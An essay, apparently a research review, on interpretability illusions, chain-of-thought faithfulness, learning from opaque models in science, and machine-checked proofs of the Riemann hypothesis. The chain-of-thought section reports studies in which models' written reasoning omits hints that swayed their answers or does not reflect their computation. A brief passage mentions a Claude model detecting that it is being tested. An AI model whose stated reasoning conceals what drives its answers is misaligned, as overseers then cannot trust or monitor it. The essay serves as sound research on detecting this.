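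Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If she does this by judging each pair, then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A mapping made to fit her responses to faces gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues report that Jing Huang and others used linear mappings to find variables inside language models, and that these helped predict how the models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira.

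Testing a mapping on new cases is better than setting a fixed limit on its complexity, because nobody has to decide in advance how a network stores information. The complicated mapping for the mango sentences failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it with names they had not used to fit it, and the program passed few of the swaps.

### Simple mappings can mislead too

Allowing only simple mappings does not remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add one unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. This unit isn't connected to anything later in the network, so it can't affect what the model writes.

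Suppose a researcher picks a direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls the verb. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" differ along this direction because of the unit. Swapping the value from the woman's sentence into the man's also moves the state along the verb direction, and if it moves far enough, the model writes "are". The test then supports a program in which women take plural verbs, although the model follows no such rule.

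Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found the same effect in an ordinary language model, without adding a unit, by using a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than the usual kind.

Nobody would believe that program about verbs, but they also found a more plausible case in an eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and other researchers had suggested that it carries a 1, the way children learn to at school. If so, swapping the "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the right linear mapping, swaps like this usually worked.

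The researchers then deleted the two directions that the mapping relied on, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks sometimes make up for a missing part, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model hadn't been using those directions. But the researchers could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying a 1 would never do. They conclude that the mapping had joined two unrelated things, a trace of whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 and a direction that shifts the answer.

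Researchers still disagree about when to call such a match an illusion. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2023. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that Makelov's definition would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. Either way, the Llama case shows that people can control a network through a program that doesn't describe how the network works. Researchers who find a match should at least check what happens when they delete the part in question.

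### Unfamiliar brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that a simplified network can pass every test on familiar data and then fail on new data. They trained small networks on strings of brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open.

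The researchers simplified the numbers the network uses to compare brackets, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the simplified network and the original made the same prediction nearly every time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. The simplification kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer ones that the original needed for harder cases.

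A different simplification erred in the other direction, by overestimating the original network's accuracy. It made the network attend only to the one bracket it scored as most relevant. The simplified network matched the original except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified one did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found the first kind of failure again in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was lowest when the task involved repeating a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single component cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

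They compare this to research on the eye. For a long time, scientists tested retinal cells with simple bars and grids. Some of these cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which no experiment with bars could have revealed.

The bracket networks were very small, and people still can't read a network just because it has fewer dimensions. But people often start from simplifications like these when they describe a network in words, so their descriptions can omit the same details. The result also makes it harder to tell which errors are harmless, because the details missing from the simplified bracket network made no difference until the arrangements changed.

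### Full understanding or useful parts

Some researchers still hope to reverse-engineer whole networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field has made a lot of progress in finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task, and that these circuits are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful. Its author has worked on making circuits sparse, so that there are few connections to follow. One reason to want full understanding is that it would make it much easier to find out why a network behaves strangely.

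Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped found the field, has given up this aim. According to interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of it is "probably dead" and sees no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) instead proposes choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks that researchers can test with today's models.

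In Nanda's example, Anthropic researchers studied how a Claude Sonnet model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. They made more progress with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, than with more complex methods. If simple tools work better on a problem people care about, it is reasonable to question whether the complex ones are useful.

One reply is that people can rarely predict what a discovery will be good for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the essay that set out the DeepMind team's new approach, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to the middle position and thinks researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

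The critics are right that improving a score is different from understanding. The carry feature in Llama would have done well on a test of control over the model's sums, yet it gave a false picture of how the model adds. But a complete account of a large network might be no use to a person. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that such networks store huge numbers of unrelated facts, the account would be far too long to learn, and people would have to choose parts of it anyway.

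The two aims therefore conflict more over how to choose which parts to study than over what a person could finally understand. Nanda would start from a practical question. Someone with the more ambitious aim would want to know how the parts fit together, partly because a description of one part can be wrong in ways that only show up in the rest of the network. Circuits that are easier to trace could help with both aims, but only if the description of each circuit is still accurate when tested on new inputs.

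### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, is much easier to read than anything researchers extract from a network's inner states. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) calls it faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Swapping can also test a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model adding 1, 2 and 6 first writes "1 + 2 = 3", and a researcher changes the 3 to a 7 before letting it continue. If the model answers 13, it is using what it wrote. If it still answers 9, it either detected the mistake or did not need that line. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models in similar ways, by cutting their reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and rewording it.

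Tests like these have often found that a model's answer depends less on its written reasoning than readers would assume. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence from Lanham's group and one other that written reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can keep writing out its reasoning long after its answer is settled.

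Written reasoning can also omit something that influenced the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 put hints in questions, and models often gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. To find this omission, researchers have to change the hint. Changing a number in the written reasoning would not reveal it, because a model could use every line it wrote and still have been influenced by the hint.

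*Lie to Me*, however, reports a study in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than models not trained to work through problems at length. The study used only one set of questions and only hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. All three reasoning models are also old now, so the result may not hold for current ones.

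Faithfulness also depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two reports from 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the right answer. This makes sense, since a model that can answer an easy question without written reasoning doesn't need to use the reasoning it writes. It also helps explain why larger models, which find more questions easy, did worse on some tests. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* concludes that people should expect faithfulness to vary with the training and the task rather than assume it.

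Even text that a model depends on may explain little. Levy and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a chain of thought is better seen as part of the model's working state, stored outside the network, than as a message to a reader. Similarly, a mathematician may need every mark on her scratch paper, but someone else who reads it might not learn why her proof works.

Researchers can also compare a model's written reasoning with the network's inner states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how the content of these states changes from layer to layer as the written reasoning goes on. The results suggest that faithfulness is related to how that content changes across layers, rather than to its content in any one layer. But the comparison requires translating inner states into words, and this mapping could match the written reasoning without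 showing what the network uses.

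## What scientists have learned from opaque models

Most scientists who use a neural network are more interested in the cells, storms or stars it makes predictions about than in the network itself. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, warns that they may learn very little from such networks.

The essay's example of a good theory is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's account of the nerve impulse, which has only four variables. Their equations predict the shape of the impulse and explain it as the result of sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. A person can hold a theory this short in her head and run through it in her imagination. AI models don't have to be short, so they can make good predictions without giving anyone a theory.

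The essay points out that the main American agencies for science and medical research receive over $50 billion a year and the national arts endowment about $200 million, so taxpayers presumably want results more than beautiful ideas. It argues that the public should still care about short theories because they carry over to new subjects. For example, psychologists devised drift-diffusion models to describe how people make decisions, and neuroscientists later used them to explain why the activity of certain single neurons ramps up.

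### Reading movements from the brain

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes in more detail how a model can predict well without providing understanding. One of her cases is trying to infer an intended arm movement from the activity of neurons in the motor cortex.

A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the arm is about to move that way. To predict the movement, researchers add up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire more. If a "down" neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron fires moderately, the arm should move down and slightly to the left. The method falsely assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread, but anyone can see roughly what it will predict. David Sussillo and colleagues later trained a neural network that controls a cursor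 faster and more accurately than the best of the simpler methods. Nobody can predict the network's output without running it, so it fails de Regt's test of intelligibility.

Chirimuuta expects this trade-off to last, even if researchers get much better at interpreting networks. Written out, the function that the network computes would have so many interacting terms that a neuroscientist still couldn't see how changing one would affect the result. The older models also helped explain why a neuron might compute one function rather than another, for instance because that function codes what the eye sees efficiently. Like Elgin and Potochnik, she concludes that a false but simple model can give more understanding than an accurate one.

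Her other case, the visual system, counts against the essay's claim that short theories carry over better to new conditions. Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained a network to predict how cells in the retina respond to a film of random flicker. The network then made fairly good predictions for films of real scenes, which the simpler models could not do. According to *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, a review of her later book, she thinks neuroscientists work with reduced versions of the brain, cut off from ordinary behaviour, rather than studying the full brain directly. Some of the older theories' simplicity may therefore have come from the experiments.

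Chirimuuta compares large networks with models that people wrote by hand. She doesn't consider whether a computer could find a model as short as the handwritten ones and nearly as accurate as the network. Research on the motion of planets suggests that this is sometimes possible, but that training a network to predict isn't enough on its own.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had one sun and up to ten planets, which moved according to Newton's laws. The network had 109 million weights and learned to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a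 forecast that no planet moves.

The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity. They trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using only a few correct answers, since a network that already represented the right quantities should need only a few. When they gave it 1% of the forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and looked for a formula that would reproduce its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's answers, and all five were wrong. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five left out distance.

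The search always returns a formula and could use sines, cosines and exponentials, so it produced odd formulas when there was no simple pattern to find. These formulas are not laws that the network follows. To check that the search worked, Vafa and colleagues repeated it with a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions, and the search found Newton's law for all five samples.

That comparison was not quite fair to the network, which had to infer the masses from the orbits. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the orbits alone could not show how strong the force on it was. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the network two correct forces from each system they tested it on. Not being given the masses can't explain the network's failure on our own solar system, because there the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was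 always 1.

The network could handle solar systems that were not in its training data, although the essay in The Transmitter describes it as having rules of thumb that worked for the ones it was trained on. It failed when the researchers asked a new kind of question about the new systems. People who understand orbits can answer both kinds of question, so a test on new cases of the same task is not enough to show understanding.

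A second experiment suggests how a network can do one task well and a related one poorly. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of the board game Othello until they almost always proposed legal moves. When a network then had to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to do the task it was trained on.

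### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the network's failure to how it received the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code. The codes started out random, so those for neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it could not work out the force. In tests on a simpler problem, using fewer bins helped much more than using longer codes. The network was also small by current standards, but that may not have been its main problem.

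Liu and colleagues then trained networks on exact coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions a network could use and measured how accurately a probe could read various quantities from its inner state. A score of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
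| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long record of positions seemed to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, while one given only two positions seemed to calculate a force, like Newton. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted better because noise affected them less, so training for accuracy alone would favour them.

The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds, because two positions show how fast a planet is moving and in which direction. To predict the third, a network has to extend that motion in a straight line and then correct for the sun's pull, so any accurate network must calculate something very close to the force. Every sun in these simulations also had the same mass. The researchers acknowledge that they had to know what to look for, and that the network never produced a written law.

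A larger model can't make up for data that fit several laws equally well. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object moving in a circle around a fixed centre. The centre might pull less strongly on distant objects, in proportion to 1/r², or more strongly, in proportion to r. If the two pulls are equal at the radius of the circle, both laws produce the same motion, and no recording of it, however long, can show which law is correct. Releasing the object from rest at twice the distance would distinguish them, because the second pull is then eight times as strong as the first. This ambiguity doesn't explain the failure of Vafa's network, because its data included many stretched orbits with the sun off-centre, and a pull that grew in proportion to distance would have put the sun in the middle.

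Later language models can run their own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a test in which a model investigates a simulated world and writes down its laws. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could run up to 16 rounds of experiments in a world where gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r instead of 1/r². It wrote a correct force law as a short program and explained it in words. The model recognised this as the standard law for gravity in two dimensions, so it could draw on textbook physics. The example shows that an opaque model can give people a short law that they can check, but not how often such models succeed.

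Vafa's team also tried three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave each model a planet's positions and ten of the 450 forces, without saying that the numbers were forces, and most of their guesses for the rest were poor. The models' training text must have stated Newton's law many times, so they apparently failed to recognise that the law applied, rather than never having learned it.

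Networks that generate video learn from pixels alone, with no equations. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that they reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees", and warns that a video can look wrong even when the network has learned the law. The answer to whether networks learn laws therefore depends on the data, the design of the network and the question researchers use to test it.

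### Getting a formula out of a network

Vafa's experiment used a method called symbolic regression to search for formulas. A computer generates many formulas, keeps those that fit the data best, and alters and combines them to make new ones. The method favours short formulas, much as description length does. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so searching directly for a formula that fits a large dataset is usually impractical.

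Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a neural network made of separate parts, then searched for a formula for each part. For a group of moving particles, one part takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second part turns the total into an acceleration. If each part had a billion candidate formulas, testing every combination would take a billion billion trials, but testing the parts separately would take two billion.

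This works only if the messages are simple enough. When a message could contain 100 numbers, the network predicted well, but the largest numbers were almost unrelated to the true forces. The researchers then allowed only two numbers for particles moving in a plane and three for particles moving in space. The messages now matched the forces almost perfectly, apart from a change of axes that is easy to undo. The researchers had to design the network so that a short account could form inside it, and people can't count on finding one in every network.

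Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem where nobody knew the answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and astronomers want to predict how much extra matter surrounds each one. The method produced a new formula based on the halo's own mass and the masses and distances of its neighbours. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers had designed by hand.

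They then repeated the work without the halos in the densest regions, a fifth of the total, and used those as a test.

| Average error | Familiar halos | Densest regions |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula from the network | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network did better on halos like those it had trained on, but the formula did much better on other halos. The search had discarded details that helped only with familiar cases. Simplifying the bracket networks, however, removed details that mattered for new cases. Simplifying a network can therefore make it either more or less reliable, and only a test on unfamiliar data can show which.

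The researchers could explain part of their formula, because close neighbours should matter more than distant ones, and heavy neighbours more than light ones. They left other details for a later study, so they had a short and accurate formula before they fully understood it.

### Newton's law from thirty years of data

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the same method to the real solar system. They used 30 years of NASA's records, at half-hour intervals, for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The network calculated a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. It also learned one number for each body that served as its mass.

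The network predicted the orbits well at first but began to drift after several months. The researchers then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the forces it calculated. The formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation, which predicted the next three years better than the network did. When the researchers replaced the force-calculating part of the network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%.

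This is a success, but the researchers had already built a good deal of physics into the network. It divided the total force on each body by its mass to get the acceleration, which is Newton's second law, and it made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, which is his third. The researchers also assumed that the laws are the same in every direction, chose coordinates that suited the problem, and allowed only formulas made by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The network and the search only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

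Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. Newton made assumptions too, but he had to come up with the second law as well as the law of gravitation. The method can help most in sciences that already have the right concepts and lack only a formula. It would be less useful to a biologist who doesn't yet know which quantities matter.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

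People can sometimes learn from an opaque model without getting a formula or even a sentence from it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human chess players did not have. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it did not copy human habits.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's inner state, and looked for directions that involved as few of its units as possible. They used both the network and the tree of future moves that AlphaZero searches, so they could find ideas behind whole plans as well as single positions. They then discarded most of the concepts they found, keeping only those that were teachable and contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. To test whether a concept was teachable, they checked whether a second AI system that lacked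 it could learn it and use it to choose moves.

For each remaining concept, the researchers picked chess positions that illustrated it. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried again. All four improved. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side.

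The study tested only four players. It compared each player only with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The players' comments suggest that they understood the plans and didn't just copy moves. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero often uses familiar ideas in positions where players following human principles would avoid them. If so, the grandmasters already knew most of the ideas and needed to learn when to use them.

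This case fits what Queloz and Beckmann say about tacit understanding. The researchers deliberately avoided putting the concepts into words and relied on the grandmasters to work out the general idea from examples. A beginner shown the same positions would probably learn nothing.

### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is harder to judge. According to the essay in The Transmitter, it offers no explanatory model that a person could reason from, and it "replaces the step where understanding would have happened". Stuart, by contrast, thinks that using it skilfully can help a biologist understand proteins better.

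They are partly talking about different questions. One is why a particular chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts the shape but doesn't explain it. A biologist with a million predicted shapes is like an astronomer with Brahe's tables of planetary positions. She has excellent material for a theory of folding that someone still has to develop.

The shape AlphaFold predicts can help explain what a protein does once it has folded. Suppose a biologist sees that a protein has a pocket where another molecule fits, and that a patient's mutation would block the pocket. She now has a possible reason why the protein no longer works. She can also predict that a different mutation, far from the pocket, would do less harm. She doesn't need to know how AlphaFold arrived at the shape, but she does need experiments to confirm that the shape is right and that the blocked pocket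 makes the patient ill. Sullivan would say these experiments reduce link uncertainty.

The essay is right about folding but too pessimistic about biology as a whole. People can use an opaque model's answer to one question to explain something else, even if the model doesn't explain that answer.

### What the successes share

Newton's law has only three quantities, which is within the limit that Halford and colleagues found for interacting variables. The dark matter formula involves many more, since a halo has about 70 neighbours on average. But the formula treats every neighbour the same way, so an astronomer can think about one at a time and then add up their effects.

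In each case, people also supplied the building blocks. Lemos's team gave the network Newton's other laws, and the grandmasters brought decades of chess experience. Vafa's network, by contrast, had only numbered bins. Finally, people tested the short account separately from the network, on later years, denser regions or new chess positions. Without these tests, they could not have distinguished Newton's law from one of the five wrong formulas.

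The cases that worked may also have been unusually easy. Physicists knew that a short law describes gravity before anyone searched a network for it, but nobody knows whether one describes the retina. Researchers could investigate by running a similar search on the network that predicts how retinal cells respond to films. If a formula with a few terms predicted responses to real scenes nearly as well as the network does, Chirimuuta's trade-off would disappear for those cells. If each extra term improved the predictions only slightly, the retina would be more like Go, and neuroscientists would have to choose between a short account that is often wrong and an accurate one that nobody can follow.

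## Machine-checked proofs that people cannot yet follow

A scientist who can't follow how a neural network reaches an answer usually can't be sure that the answer is right. But in mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof that nobody has read, so mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true before anyone knows why.

### A proof too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Their plan is short. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed how to shrink any map that contains one of these arrangements, and how to turn a four-colouring of the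 smaller map into one for the original. The smallest map would therefore need only four colours, so no map needs five.

A country with three neighbours shows how shrinking works. If we remove it and colour the rest of the map with four colours, its neighbours use at most three of them, so at least one is left for the missing country. The arrangements on the list were much harder, and the computer needed more than 1,000 hours to check them.

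The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through one and see that it works. Nobody could do this for the proof of the four-colour theorem. Part of the evidence for the theorem was a successful run on a reliable machine, which is more like an experimental result. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has to change what they mean by "proof".

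Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, and that a new way of checking doesn't change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians who calculate by hand also rely on evidence that they calculate reliably. These are good replies to the question of whether mathematicians know the theorem, but they don't explain why four colours are enough.

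The geometer William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand it, and a computer's confirmation that it was true did not satisfy them. Neil Robertson and three colleagues later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check the whole proof, including its logic. That settled any remaining doubts, but the explanation still depended on hundreds of separate cases.

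### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it grew out of a debugging program that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, starting from a few axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however the proof was found. But the kernel doesn't check whether the definitions match what mathematicians intend. Someone who defined "prime" wrongly could prove a worthless theorem about primes with no logical error, so people still have to read the statement of the theorem.

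Mathematicians have used Lean to check arguments that somebody already largely understood. Peter Scholze had a proof with so many moving parts that he thought he might have missed something, so he asked Lean users whether they could enter it into the program (Quanta Magazine, 2021). He already had the ideas and used Lean to make sure they were right. With the Riemann hypothesis, people were certain the proof was right before they understood it.

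### Seventeen million lines

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to values of s where the sum makes no sense, including complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of s at which the function equals zero has real part ½. These values, called zeros, determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is too high by 130. If this hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis.

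On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to the Riemann zeta function. Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. The only explanation in ordinary language was a four-page note that describes the mathematics in fragments, according to Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

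The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contained the statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, thanks to a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which one checker found no errors in 1,484,729 definitions and results.

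Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had produced the document for his own amusement and didn't publish it. Theorem 1 began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Maier wrote that on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from start to finish. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

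### Making it shorter

Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. A number theorist writing for colleagues would cite these theories, so most of the 17 million lines are not new mathematics.

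On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite of the proof in two editions. The shorter edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. The longer one has about 300,000 lines, with a clearer structure and notes for human readers. People who wanted to understand the proof needed the longer edition, much as textbooks use five logical connectives even though one would be enough.

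Other people wrote accounts in ordinary mathematical language, mostly using AI systems to draft them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, condenses the argument into three sentences, though shorter accounts leave more out.

| Account | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Compact Lean edition | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
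| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Steps that it lists as taken on trust |
| Summary in the illustrated guide | Three sentences | Nearly everything |

Rubinstein's guide, which covers only the zeta function, derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single inequality about prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms, without fully proving any of them. Readers can learn how the proof is organised and which parts they are still taking from the Lean code. By 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne was speaking about the proof in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre.

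A readable account also has to match the proof that the computer checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier AI result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof does not match the written proof published with it. A reader of the written version could trust an argument that nobody had checked. This is the problem of faithfulness again, but it is easier to solve here because people can translate the written argument into Lean step by step and see whether it still works.

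### A proof that experts read in two weeks

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker because it allows zeros with real parts above ½, up to some fixed limit below 1. The error in counting primes up to x could then grow like x^0.9, for example, instead of roughly like the square root of x. Even so, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

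A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was among the 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026. By 19 October experts had worked out how the proof worked, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It combined existing concepts in a way nobody had noticed, though mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł, who were among those experts, had pioneered some of the techniques it used, so they could recognise those parts of the proof without having to learn them, much as a chess master recognises groups of pieces.

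On the same day, Terence Tao published a sketch of a related proof that rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions extremely close to 1. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to explore such arguments through the "tenth discriminant" problem, a question connected with Siegel zeros that mathematicians settled decades ago. Trying a new method on a problem with a known answer is a good way to find out what each part of the method does.

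Reading the AI proof about Siegel zeros gave Alpöge an explanation and helped to produce another AI proof within weeks. He recognised the argument as a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but with one ingredient missing. He and Claude then looked for a way to put that ingredient back.

### Answers and solutions

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) think a checked proof that nobody understands is only half of what mathematicians want. They distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping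 some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, so they say a certified answer is not yet a solution.

They don't think ideas are enough either. A persuasive argument with gaps can hold a field back, because others can't build on it safely. Such gaps can be hard to see, as in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI and made public on the same day as Alpöge's. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean and found that all of it depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

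De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add an argument about trust. A mathematician can in principle check every step of an ordinary proof herself, without taking anybody's word for it. This argument is weaker against Lean than it seems. Anyone with a fairly ordinary computer can compile the compact edition in an hour or two, so she doesn't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. She does have to trust the checking programs, but several people wrote them separately, and the programs all agree. Teller's reply to Tymoczko works here too. De Toffoli and Duede are right, though, that the computer can't give her a reason why the theorem is true.

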